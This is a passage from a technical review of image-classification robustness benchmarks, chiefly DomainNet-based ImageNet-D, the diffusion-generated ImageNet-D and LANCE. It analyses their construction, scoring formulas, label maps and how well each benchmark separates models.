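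| Model | Test | Unadapted | Best adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-A | 47.9 | 58.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-R | 74.0 | 79.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-C | 25.5 | 35.0 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-A | 45.1 | 61.8 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-R | 89.3 | 91.5 |

SigLIP gained only 2.2 points on ImageNet-R, but that removed about a fifth of the remaining errors. EfficientNet-L2's gain in 2021 removed about a quarter.

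These figures overstate what a user could expect, because the best method differs between benchmarks. With CLIP, the best method on ImageNet-C adjusts normalisation layers, but it raised average accuracy on four natural shifts by less than one percentage point. The best method on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R learns a small correction to the text encoding of each class, but it raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by only 2 points. Another method improved accuracy on most natural shifts but reduced it to 4.5% on ImageNet-C.

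SigLIP's gain of almost 17 points on ImageNet-A came from ZERO, a method that changes no parameters. It makes altered copies of the image, keeps those on which the model is most confident and takes a vote among the model's predictions for them. Part of the gain may come from better views of the object, since the zoom study by Taesiri and colleagues found that framing mattered a great deal on ImageNet-A. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ZERO raised SigLIP's accuracy by only 1.9 points.

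Adaptation seems to help less when a new test set closely resembles the training data. In *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming*, the largest gain was 7.0 points on ImageNet-R but only 0.4 on ImageNetV2.

The older drawbacks of test-time adaptation also remain. Sheng and colleagues found that every method they checked raised the average calibration error of a CLIP ResNet-50, which was 6.1% before adaptation. The method that did best for SigLIP on ImageNet-R raised it to 36.5%. All but one of the single-image methods they compared lowered the average accuracy, across ten specialised datasets, of a CLIP model fine-tuned to resist adversarial changes. Some methods are also slow. One that creates extra views with an image generator took 21 seconds per picture, or nearly 44 hours for all of ImageNet-A.

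ImageNet-C at its highest severity remains difficult for fairly large models, even after adaptation. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 50.4% accuracy for CLIP ViT-L/14 with its best method, and *When Small Guides Large* (2025) reports 73.6% for a large vision transformer adapted together with two smaller networks. On ImageNet-A, adaptation can improve the strongest encoders much less, because they are already near the limit set by wrong labels.

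## ImageNet-D from DomainNet: an old dataset turned into a harder test

Rusak and colleagues thought that ImageNet-C, -R and -A left models little room for improvement, so they proposed a harder benchmark, ImageNet-D, in the same 2021 paper. They built it entirely from DomainNet, an existing collection of images of objects in several styles, and matched its classes with ImageNet's so that they could test any ImageNet classifier on it. An unrelated 2024 benchmark of generated images is also called ImageNet-D, so "DomainNet ImageNet-D" is a clearer name for the older one.

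ImageNet-D, built from DomainNet, lowered scores. After adaptation, EfficientNet-L2 had an error of 17.4% on ImageNet-R, but between 27.9% and 99.4% on the six domains of ImageNet-D. However, the average score on ImageNet-D separates similar networks less well than the older benchmarks do. Only one of its domains spreads them out more than ImageNet-R does, and the difference is slight.

### DomainNet's six domains

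Saturation was also the reason for building DomainNet. In *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018) pointed out that methods had reached about 90% accuracy on Office, a set of images of office objects, and about 99% on Digit-Five, a set of images of digits. Both datasets are used to study domain adaptation, in which a model learns from labelled images of one kind and then classifies images of another. Peng and colleagues wanted a larger dataset with several kinds of images to learn from. The 2019 Visual Domain Adaptation Challenge used DomainNet as its dataset.

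| Domain | Contents | Images per class (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Photographs | 510 |
| Painting | Paintings of the object | 220 |
| Clipart | Clip art | 150 |
| Sketch | Sketches | 220 |
| Infograph | Infographics that feature the object | 150 |
| Quickdraw | Doodles by players of the online game "Quick, Draw!" | 500 |

All six domains have the same 345 classes. For every domain except Quickdraw, the team searched several image search engines for the name of a class and a domain, such as "aeroplane painting". Twenty annotators then spent about 2,500 hours removing unsuitable results. Two of them checked each image, and the team kept it only if both agreed. This left 423,500 of the 1.2 million downloaded images. The Quickdraw images come from a game that stores drawings as series of points, which the team joined with smooth curves.

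### Matching 164 classes with ImageNet's labels

An ImageNet classifier answers with one of 1,000 ImageNet classes, so its answers do not match DomainNet's labels. Researchers in domain adaptation usually solve this by retraining the model on DomainNet's classes, but then they are no longer testing the original classifier. Rusak and colleagues instead built a map between the two sets of labels:

1. Match the names of DomainNet's classes with ImageNet's labels automatically.
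2. Correct the matches by hand. The automatic step had linked "hot dog" to dogs, and had left the orangutan out of "monkey" because its ImageNet label does not contain that word.
3. Accept several ImageNet classes where one DomainNet class covers them all, or where ImageNet's own classes are hard to tell apart, such as "cellular telephone" and "dial phone".
4. Drop the DomainNet classes that have no counterpart in ImageNet.
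5. Classify the photographs in the Real domain and check that the predictions mostly fall on the right classes.

This left 164 DomainNet classes, mapped to 463 ImageNet classes. As in multi-label evaluation, a prediction is correct if it matches any of the ImageNet classes mapped to the image's DomainNet class.

Of the 164 classes, 102 accept a single ImageNet class and 32 accept two, but "monkey" and "snake" each accept 28, "bird" accepts 39 and "dog" accepts 132. The paper describes all 132 as dog breeds, but ImageNet has only 120 breeds, so the list probably includes some wild relatives. The sets have 511 entries in total, so some ImageNet classes count as correct for more than one DomainNet class.

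Rusak and colleagues considered using ImageNet's class hierarchy to build their map, as Taori and colleagues had done for their video tests. They chose to clean their map by hand instead, because Radford and colleagues had found that maps built from the hierarchy can be inaccurate.

Merging classes makes the task easier because confusing two breeds of dog no longer counts as an error. ResNet-50's error is 23.9% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but 12.1% on photographs of the mapped classes when the map is applied. The 12.1% figure is the better baseline for measuring how much error DomainNet's pictures add.

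### Mean domain error

The benchmark's summary score is the mean domain error (mDE), which works like ImageNet-C's mCE. Write E(f, d) for the top-1 error of model f on domain d. Then

- domain error: DE(f, d) = E(f, d) / E(AlexNet, d)
- mean domain error: mDE(f) = (1/6) Σ_d DE(f, d), usually multiplied by 100

In both versions of the paper, the second formula omits the normalisation and gives the plain average of E(f, d). But the published scores for unadapted models show that the team divided by AlexNet's error, as the ResNet-50 calculation below confirms.

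| Domain | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 error (%) | Domain error × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 54.9 | 40.1 | 73.1 |
| Painting | 79.1 | 65.1 | 82.3 |
| Clipart | 84.0 | 76.0 | 90.5 |
| Sketch | 91.2 | 82.0 | 89.9 |
| Infograph | 95.1 | 89.6 | 94.2 |
| Quickdraw | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| Average | 84.0 | 75.3 | 88.2 |

The last column averages to the published mDE of 88.2, whereas the printed formula would give 75.3. The distinction matters when comparing figures because the 2021 abstract gives the benchmark's difficulty as "58.2% error", which is close to EfficientNet-L2's plain average, not its mDE of 67.2.

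If ResNet-50's error in every domain matched its 12.1% on ordinary photographs, its mDE would be only about 15, so there was plenty of room for improvement. But much of that room was in Quickdraw and Infograph, where even the best network tested got most images wrong.

### Adaptation helped on four domains and hurt on two

Rusak and colleagues adapted EfficientNet-L2 to each domain, using the settings they had chosen on ImageNet-C's held-out corruptions. The table shows the model's top-1 error in percent.

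| Domain | Unadapted | Entropy minimisation | Robust pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 29.2 | 28.7 | 27.9 |
| Painting | 42.7 | 41.7 | 40.9 |
| Clipart | 45.0 | 39.8 | 37.9 |
| Sketch | 56.4 | 48.0 | 51.5 |
| Infograph | 77.9 | 91.3 | 94.3 |
| Quickdraw | 98.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| mDE | 67.2 | 66.8 | 67.2 |

Adapting with robust pseudo-labels lowered the error by 7.1 points on Clipart and raised it by 16.4 points on Infograph, but the mDE was 67.2 both before and after.

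The team suspects that poor pseudo-labels caused the failures. A network that learns from its own guesses improves if the right guesses can correct the wrong ones. For example, if it recognises most sketches of a guitar, training on those can teach it to recognise the rest. On Quickdraw, only 1.6% of EfficientNet-L2's initial guesses were right, so almost every training example taught it a wrong answer. Neither the robust loss nor entropy minimisation protects against this when the network is confident in a wrong label.

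This explanation fits Quickdraw better than Infograph. ResNet-50 started with a higher error on Infograph than EfficientNet-L2 did, so more of its pseudo-labels were wrong, yet adaptation lowered its error from 89.6% to 85.1%. Its error on Clipart also fell, from 76.0% to 63.6%. Poor pseudo-labels therefore do not always make a model worse. The two networks also used different learning rates, and only ResNet-50 received new normalisation statistics. A learning rate that suited EfficientNet-L2 on corrupted photographs may have been too high for infographics.

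### Inconsistent mDEs for the adapted ResNet-50s

For unadapted networks and for EfficientNet-L2, the published mDEs match the published domain errors. For adapted ResNet-50s they do not.

| ResNet-50 adapted with | Published mDE | mDE calculated from the domain errors |
|---|---|---|
| New normalisation statistics | 80.2 | 85.9 |
| Entropy minimisation | 77.3 | 82.4 |
| Robust pseudo-labels | 76.1 | 81.1 |

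The paper also reports results for six ResNet-50s with special training, such as AugMix or DeepAugment. With robust pseudo-labels, their published mDEs are 2 to 4 points lower than their domain errors imply. The discrepancy varies between models, which changes their ranking. After adaptation, the ordinary ResNet-50 has a lower published mDE than a version trained on the artwork textures of Stylized ImageNet, but its average domain error is the worst of all seven networks.

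The discrepancy also casts doubt on one of the paper's control experiments. To check the ImageNet-C settings, the team also chose settings for each domain by how well they worked on the other five. With these settings, ResNet-50 had mDEs of 81.3 with robust pseudo-labels and 82.4 with entropy minimisation. These are about 5 points worse than the published mDEs for the ImageNet-C settings, so the team concluded that the ImageNet-C settings were better. But the mDEs calculated from the domain errors for the ImageNet-C settings are 81.1 and 82.4, almost the same as in the control, so those settings may have no advantage for ResNet-50. For EfficientNet-L2, whose figures are consistent, the ImageNet-C settings were better by about 2 points.

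### Predictions that name the style

The team also found that an unadapted ResNet-50 frequently labelled clip art and paintings "comic book", infographics "website" and sketches "envelope". In their words, it "predicts the domain rather than the class". They found no such pattern in the Real domain, and on Quickdraw most of its predictions made no sense.

Some of these predictions are arguably right. A page with text, charts and a small kangaroo does look like a website, and an ImageNet annotator might have labelled it as one. The shift can therefore change the correct answer as well as the picture, on Infograph more than on the other domains. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* used a language model and CLIP to describe DomainNet images that CLIP had matched poorly with their labels. Among these, infographics labelled "sheep" tended to be about the leather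 industry, those labelled "banana" contained recipes, and those labelled "kangaroo" showed different types of fish.

### How much of the error comes from the label map

The map covers 463 ImageNet classes, but models can still predict any of the 1,000. A prediction from the other 537 always counts as wrong. When researchers test models on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, they usually restrict predictions to each dataset's 200 classes.

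Rusak and colleagues measured the effect by discarding the images for which ResNet-50 predicted an unmapped class and recalculating its error on the rest. If r is the share of images discarded and e is the error on the rest, the total error is r + (1 − r)e.

| Domain | Discarded images (%) | Error on the rest (%) | Total error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 27.6 | 17.2 | 40.1 |
| Painting | 42.4 | 39.5 | 65.1 |
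| Sketch | 47.9 | 65.6 | 82.0 |
| Infograph | 74.6 | 59.3 | 89.6 |
| Quickdraw | 76.1 | 96.7 | 99.2 |

(The paper gives 59.0% for both figures on Clipart. That would imply a total error of 83.2% instead of the reported 76.0%, so at least one of them must be a misprint.)

On Real, predictions outside the map account for 27.6 of the 40.1 points of error, or more than two thirds. When ResNet-50 did predict a mapped class, its error was 17.2%, not much higher than its 13.4% on ordinary ImageNet photographs under the same filter. Much of Real's apparent difficulty therefore comes from the label map and how the benchmark uses it.

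The 17.2% underestimates the error ResNet-50 would make if it had to choose among the mapped classes, because discarding an image removes a mistake without requiring a new answer. Restricting the choice could lower the total error to 12.5% at best, if ResNet-50 then classified every discarded image correctly. The real figure would lie between that and 40.1%.

Some predictions outside the map are reasonable, because DomainNet gives each image a single label even when the image shows several objects. Among the photographs that CLIP matched poorly with their labels, pictures of teapots tended to include coffee mugs, and pictures of chandeliers showed rooms with large beds. A model that names the mug or the bed is right about what is in the picture but gets no credit unless the map accepts that answer for the image's label. The check in step 5 of building the map would probably have missed this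 problem, because it compared mapped classes with one another.

### Harder, but less able to separate similar networks

The seven ResNet-50s differ only in their training, so they are a good test of whether the benchmark separates similar models.

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-R (error, %) | DomainNet ImageNet-D (mDE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 63.9 | 88.2 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 69.3 | 58.5 | 85.6 |
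| ANT (misleading noise) | 62.4 | 61.0 | 86.9 |
| ANT and Stylized ImageNet | 60.7 | 53.7 | 83.1 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 58.9 | 85.4 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 53.2 | 83.4 |
| Difference between best and worst | 23.1 | 10.7 | 5.1 |

The networks' scores differ least on DomainNet ImageNet-D, the hardest of the three benchmarks. The benchmarks use different scales, but this still holds when all scores are converted to top-1 error. The networks then differ by about 18 points on ImageNet-C, 10.7 on ImageNet-R and 4.6 on DomainNet ImageNet-D.

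The individual domains show why.

| Domain | Lowest error (%) | Highest error (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 70.3 | 82.0 | 11.7 |
| Clipart | 68.4 | 76.0 | 7.6 |
| Painting | 58.7 | 65.1 | 6.4 |
| Quickdraw | 95.5 | 99.2 | 3.7 |
| Real | 39.0 | 40.8 | 1.8 |
| Infograph | 88.1 | 89.6 | 1.5 |

Quickdraw has a floor effect. Random guessing among the 1,000 ImageNet classes would be right about 0.3% of the time, and AlexNet's accuracy is also 0.3%. The ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 0.8% and EfficientNet-L2 only 1.6%, although EfficientNet-L2 is far stronger on every other domain. Infograph is close to the floor, with all seven ResNet-50s getting about nine out of ten images wrong.

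Real has a small spread for a different reason. It consists of photographs, and these training methods barely change accuracy on ordinary photographs. The small spread correctly reflects that the networks are about equally good at the task.

The Sketch domain separates the seven networks slightly better than ImageNet-R does. If the mapped classes have a typical number of images, the domain has about 36,000 images, and the standard error of a difference between two networks is only about 0.3 points. Averaging Sketch with the other five domains hides most of this information.

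Comparing a weak network with a much stronger one gives a similar result. ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-L2 are 40.4 points apart on ImageNet-R, and the gap is smaller on every ImageNet-D domain. It is 31.0 points on Clipart, 25.6 on Sketch and 0.8 on Quickdraw.

Rusak and colleagues argued that ImageNet-D was more challenging because even the best models scored 20 to 30 points worse on it than on ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R. The ImageNet-R comparison, however, sets an mDE against a plain error. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has an mDE of 83.4 and an ImageNet-R error of 53.2%, but its average error over the six ImageNet-D domains is 71.3%, so the gap in plain error is 18 points rather than 30. ImageNet-D is still harder, but that does not make it better at separating models.

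### What separate domains add

Rusak and colleagues' better argument for their benchmark is that it gives separate results for each style, while ImageNet-R pools them. They proposed moving from single-domain to multi-domain tests, as researchers in domain adaptation already do.

Two of the ResNet-50s, one trained with ANT and Stylized ImageNet and the other with DeepAugment and AugMix, are half a point apart on ImageNet-R and 0.3 points apart in mDE. They differ more on individual domains. The first has a lower error on sketches, at 70.3% against 75.2%, while the second has a lower error on paintings, at 58.7% against 60.6%. The first is therefore the better choice for classifying sketches, which neither average shows.

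The averages also depend on uninformative domains. Without Quickdraw, the second network has the lower mDE, at 80.4 against 80.5. The first network leads in the full mDE because it classifies 4.5% of the doodles correctly, compared with 1.8% for the second.

The team compared each domain with the older benchmarks using Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similarly two tests rank the same models. Averaged over the six domains, the correlation was 0.54 with ImageNet-C and 0.73 with ImageNet-R. The correlation with ImageNet-R was above 0.8 for every domain except Real, where it was almost zero. The five domains of drawings, paintings and graphics therefore rank these networks much as ImageNet-R does, so they add detail more than a new kind of test. Real measures something else, and its ranking is closer to ImageNet-C's.

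These correlations rest on only seven networks, so a single rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. The published scores give the mDE itself a correlation of 0.85 with ImageNet-R and 0.61 with ImageNet-C, so only the first would be significant.

### Later use of the benchmark

Some research on test-time adaptation uses a reduced version of the benchmark. *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (2023) uses ImageNet-D109, which keeps five of the domains and omits Quickdraw. An unadapted ResNet-50 has an average error of 58.8% across the five domains, with a low of 24.2% on Real and a high of 81.0% on Infograph. All five errors are lower than on the original benchmark.

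Separate domains let an experimenter control the order in which a model sees different styles. The table gives ResNet-50's average error in percent under three arrangements. TENT is a form of entropy minimisation, and EATA is a version of it that skips images that resemble earlier ones or on which the model is very uncertain.

| Method | One domain after another | Domains mixed | Images of the same class arriving together |
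|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 58.8 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| New normalisation statistics | 55.1 | 56.2 | 92.8 |
| TENT | 52.9 | 56.1 | – |
| EATA | 51.6 | 53.3 | – |

With the domains mixed, TENT was only slightly better than recomputing the normalisation statistics. When images of the same class arrived together, recomputing the statistics made the network almost useless, probably because the new statistics reflected the current class instead of the style.

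Some adaptation studies omit the original benchmark. *DOME* (2026), for instance, uses ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, a protocol it calls standard. Its results still support testing styles separately. DOME ties with an earlier method, DeYO, at 68.7% accuracy on ImageNet-R and leads it by only 0.3 points on ImageNet-C, but scores 53.9% to DeYO's 50.3% on ImageNet-Sketch.

The label map has also become less necessary, because a CLIP model can choose directly among DomainNet's 345 class names. An OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 has an accuracy of 85.7% on Real, 66.0% on Sketch, 49.6% on Infograph and 12.7% on Quickdraw. These scores are not directly comparable with those on the mapped version. But 12.7% is far above the 0.3% expected from guessing, so Quickdraw can now separate some models.

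### Splitting DomainNet by how well CLIP already knows each image

The OpenCLIP scores come from *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, which made another harder test out of DomainNet and four similar datasets. The study asked whether methods for generalising to new domains really teach a model anything, or whether they only preserve what it learned from web images. Its authors split the test images by an alignment score, the cosine similarity between the model's encoding of the image I and its encoding of the correct label T:

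s(I, T) = ⟨f_image(I), f_text(T)⟩ / ( ‖f_image(I)‖ · ‖f_text(T)‖ )

They calculated this score with an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 before any further training, and sorted the images as follows:

- Below 0.15: excluded. In samples of 100 DomainNet images, 65% of the labels were wrong at scores below 0.05, and about a third between 0.05 and 0.15.
- From 0.15 to 0.21: "out-of-pretraining".
- From 0.21 to 0.40: "in-pretraining".
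- Above 0.40: excluded, because such images often contain the label as written text, which CLIP can read.

The first exclusion removed 7.6% of DomainNet, and the last removed almost none of it. The authors then trained the model on five domains and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each domain. The table gives the average accuracy on DomainNet in percent. CLIPood and MIRO are methods that keep a model close to its original state during training. The last row gives the result for a model that also trained on images from the test domain.

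| Method | In-pretraining | Out-of-pretraining | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP without further training | 74.9 | 26.3 | 59.5 |
| Ordinary training | 63.1 | 22.3 | 50.5 |
| MIRO with averaged weights | 78.2 | 33.1 | 62.4 |
| CLIPood | 78.9 | 33.9 | 63.6 |
| Training that includes the test domain | 81.6 | 48.8 | 70.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the other domains lowered OpenCLIP's overall accuracy by 9 points and helped only on Quickdraw, where accuracy rose from 12.7% to 19.0%. The better methods improved on the original model, but they did well mainly on images that that model already matched with the right label. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the other domains reached only 7.6%, so nearly all of the accuracy depended on pretraining.

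The authors also split the images by visual similarity to the closest picture in LAION-400M, the model's training set. The accuracy gap was much smaller, with 61.4% on the more similar DomainNet images and 55.3% on the others. They concluded that having similar pictures in the training data matters less than how well the model learned to connect them with the right words.

However, the comparison favours the alignment score because it is closely tied to the model's own predictions. CLIP is likely to misclassify an image with a low score for the correct label. The split therefore resembles the filtering behind ImageNet-A, with OpenCLIP as the surrogate model. The last row of the table supports this reading. Even a model trained on the test domain loses 33 points between the two groups, compared with 45 for CLIPood, so most of the gap remains when the style is familiar. Small objects also tended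 to have lower scores, and 11% of sampled labels were still wrong at scores between 0.15 and 0.20.

The images that OpenCLIP matches poorly seem to be hard for other models too. On Office-Home, a set of household and office objects, a model that started from OpenCLIP scored 90.7% on the well-matched images and 60.0% on the others. A model that started from DINOv2, which was trained without any text, scored 87.4% and 58.9%.

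The harder part of DomainNet, its out-of-pretraining images, is not clearly better for comparing methods. Excluding the untrained model and the one that saw the test domain, accuracies span 11.6 points on the out-of-pretraining images, 15.8 on the in-pretraining images and 13.1 on the full set. CLIPood leads MIRO with averaged weights by 0.8 points on the out-of-pretraining images and 1.2 on the full set. But the split does change some rankings. Averaged over all five datasets, MIRO alone beats weight averaging alone on the in-pretraining images (81.7% to 79.8%) but trails it on the out-of-pretraining images (52.4% to 53.0%).

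## Generated images selected for failure: the second ImageNet-D and the Goldilocks tests

The 2024 benchmark ImageNet-D is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name built from DomainNet. It consists of 4,835 pictures of everyday objects with unusual settings, textures or materials, such as a bench in a swimming pool. In *ImageNet-D*, Chenshuang Zhang and colleagues describe how they made the pictures with Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, and kept only those that four existing models all misclassified.

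*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) automates this approach and replaces the human reviewers with an object detector. Accuracy drops sharply on both tests, but there is little evidence that either separates models better than older tests do.

### How Zhang and colleagues built diffusion ImageNet-D

The team built the set in five steps:

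1. Take the 113 classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet, and pair each one with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials.
2. Generate images from short prompts, such as "A backpack in the wheat field" or "A knitted backpack". The class named in the prompt becomes the label.
3. Keep the images that four surrogate models all misclassify. The surrogates were CLIP ViT-L/14, its higher-resolution version, CLIP's ResNet-50 and an ordinary ResNet-50.
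4. Have graduate students remove images that are unusable or show more than one class.
5. Have paid online workers judge a sample of the result.

The final set has 3,764 images with unusual backgrounds, 498 with unusual textures and 573 with unusual materials, so the overall score mostly reflects backgrounds.

Ten workers judged each sampled image by answering whether they could recognise the object and whether someone could use the thing shown as that object. A yes to either question counted as acceptance. The question about use is lenient, because a picture counts as a chair if someone could sit on the object, even if it looks more like something else. The team mixed in repeated images and images with known answers, and discarded the work of anyone who failed these checks. Agreement among the remaining 679 workers was 91.1%.

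### Selection supplied most of the difficulty

Before selection, CLIP ViT-L/14 correctly classified 95.8% of the generated images with unusual backgrounds, 94.0% of those with unusual textures and 93.8% of those with unusual materials, compared with 74.6% of ImageNet photographs and 66.9% of ObjectNet. The generated images were easier for this model than ordinary photographs until the team removed every image the model had classified correctly.

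Zhang and colleagues also applied the same selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent for three models that were not used as surrogates. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 are vision-language models that answer in words.

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | Photographs that the surrogates misclassified | Diffusion ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 11.1 | 21.9 |
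| LLaVA | 79.3 | 41.4 | 49.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 65.2 | 72.0 |

The team took this as evidence that generated images can expose shared failures about as well as photographs can. But it also means that selection alone can make a test this hard, without unusual scenes. Some of the photographs' extra difficulty may come from wrong ImageNet labels, since the team reports no human check of this set.

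The paper gives accuracy before selection only for CLIP ViT-L/14, so networks trained only on ImageNet may have found the generated scenes harder than CLIP did. A training experiment suggests that unfamiliarity with generated images does matter for such networks. The team continued training an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18, either on ImageNet alone or with 111,098 extra images, which were either ImageNet photographs or generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly.

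| Extra training images | ImageNet (%) | ObjectNet (%) | Diffusion ImageNet-D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| ImageNet photographs | 59.8 | 24.8 | 10.4 |
| Easy generated images | 56.6 | 26.1 | 27.9 |

Training on easy generated images more than tripled the ResNet-18's score on diffusion ImageNet-D, but on ObjectNet it raised accuracy only 1.3 points more than training on extra photographs did. The ResNet-18 also overtook CLIP ViT-B/16 on diffusion ImageNet-D, where CLIP scored 21.9%, although CLIP is twice as accurate as the ResNet-18 on ObjectNet. A high score can therefore come from training on similar generated images, much as a high score on ImageNet-R can come from training on drawings. This is a greater concern for recent models if their web data includes generated images.

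### Whether shared failures transfer to other models

The test would be of little use if its images were hard only for the four surrogate models used to select them. Zhang and colleagues call failures transferable if models that played no part in the selection also have low accuracy on the images that the surrogates get wrong. To test for this, they built trial sets from the shared failures of one to eight surrogates and scored CLIP ViT-B/16, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 on each set. Accuracy fell as they added surrogates, but more slowly after the fourth, so they used four.

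As with ImageNet-Hard, stricter selection also raises the share of bad images, which here include ones where Stable Diffusion failed to draw a recognisable object. The trial sets probably included such images, because people reviewed the images only after selection. The falling accuracy therefore reflects both weaknesses the models share and failures of the generator.

Even after human review, the benchmark was hard for the models of the time. The table lists accuracies in percent. The vision-language models in the last five rows chose between only two labels.

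| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Diffusion ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.7 | 32.3 | 12.6 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 62.5 | 42.9 | 22.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64.1 | 43.7 | 21.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 54.9 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA | 79.3 | 76.0 | 49.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 77.6 | 72.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.1 | 78.7 | 72.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 13 billion parameters | 86.8 | 80.0 | 72.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 34 billion parameters | 85.8 | 77.5 | 64.8 |

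ResNet-101's ImageNet score is about 10 points lower than usual, probably because the team used only the 113 shared classes. The results are from 2024, so they do not show how hard the benchmark is for current models.

For conventional networks, the benchmark lowered scores and brought them closer together. The paper's 17 ImageNet-trained networks span 15.3 points on ImageNet, 12.9 on ObjectNet and only 7.0 on diffusion ImageNet-D. Sampling error is only about a third smaller for scores near 10%, which is not enough to make up for the narrower range.

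Scores vary more among the vision-language models. The two versions of LLaVA-NeXT are one point apart on ImageNet but eight points apart on diffusion ImageNet-D, far more than sampling error would explain. The way the team questioned these models makes it harder to tell whether the gap reflects robustness.

### Three CLIP surrogates out of four

As with ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard, the selection probably penalises models that resemble the surrogates. Three of the four surrogates were CLIP models, so other CLIP models should be at a disadvantage.

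The scores fit this explanation. CLIP ViT-B/16 is 12 points ahead of CLIP ResNet-101 on ObjectNet and 5.5 points ahead on ImageNet, but the two are tied on diffusion ImageNet-D. ViT-B/16 may have lost its lead because the filter removed images that the stronger CLIP ViT-L/14 gets right, which include most of the images ViT-B/16 gets right. The CLIP models still beat the ImageNet-trained networks, even though the selection probably worked against them.

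Language tests provide more systematic evidence. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four test sets with each of 18 models and measured how the filter changed the rankings. Except for the weakest models, nearly every model fell several places when the filter used the same pretrained model. The choice of filter also changed how models unrelated to the filtering model ranked against each other.

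Stronger filters made the tests harder but brought the models' scores closer together. On MNLI, a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. The scores were so close that a few items could change the models' ranking. The filters were also more likely to select items whose labels human annotators had disagreed about.

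Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering with a diverse group of models might reduce the bias against any one of them, though the filter would still collect disputed items. Zhang and colleagues used a group of models that was not very diverse.

### A choice between two labels

Conventional classifiers and CLIP models choose from a long list of classes. Zhang and colleagues instead asked the vision-language models to name the main object by choosing between two labels, the correct one and the wrong one in which CLIP ViT-L/14 had the most confidence.

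Guessing is right half the time on a two-choice question, so LLaVA's 49.65% is chance level. The format also makes the other models' losses look smaller. If a model answers some questions correctly without guessing and guesses evenly on the rest, a score of s means it answered a share 2s − 1 without guessing. By that estimate, MiniGPT-4's share fell 33.6 points, from 77.5% to 43.9%, twice the drop in its reported accuracy.

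The choice of wrong label adds another bias, because it is the mistake CLIP was most likely to make. LLaVA uses the image encoder from CLIP ViT-L/14, which may explain its poor result. But sharing an encoder with a surrogate does not guarantee a poor result, since LLaVA-1.5 uses the encoder from the higher-resolution surrogate and scored 72.0%. The printed prompt also lists the correct label first. If the team never changed the order, a model that favours the first option would have an advantage.

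*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* measured how much the answer options affect accuracy, using 625 ordinary ImageNet photographs and the original labels. GPT-4o was right 99.6% of the time when the three wrong options were random, 90.7% when they were classes that another model often confuses with the correct one, and 74.7% when it had to choose among all 1,000 classes. *DatBench* (DatologyAI Team, 2026) reports that turning multiple-choice questions into open ones lowered scores by up to 35%. MiniGPT-4's 72.0% and CLIP ViT-B/16's 21.9% come from different tasks, so the gap between them does not show which model recognises these objects better.

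### LANCE: edited photographs without selection

An earlier method gives an idea of how much edited scenes lower accuracy when no model selects the failures. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, started from ImageNet photographs and changed one thing at a time:

1. A captioning model describes the photograph.
2. A language model changes the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the style, but keeps the words for the labelled class.
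3. An image generator edits the photograph to match the new caption while keeping the rest as similar as possible.
4. Automatic checks discard edits that appear to change the label or that the picture does not reflect.

In one example, changing the dogs in front of a sled from huskies to schnauzers stopped a ResNet-50 from recognising a dog sled. Each new picture can be compared with its original, so the change in the caption suggests a cause for the failure.

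The team tested 15 classes that models tend to recognise from their surroundings. As a control, they passed the photographs through the generator without changing the captions. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original photographs | Regenerated without edits | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 74.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4 | 85.2 | 81.2 |
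| CLIP | 56.3 | 55.9 | 48.3 |

Edits lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points, while the generator itself made almost no difference. ViT-B and ConvNeXt tied on the originals and were 2.2 points apart on the edited pictures. With about 780 edited pictures and scores treated as independent, the standard error of that gap is about 2 points, so the test is too small to show that the models differ.

Fifteen people reviewed 50 of the images and judged the original label still plausible 95% of the time. Some edits accidentally removed the labeled object. For example, one edit changed the caption of a "space bar" image from a typewriter to a stapler.

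### The Goldilocks method: three rounds of edits

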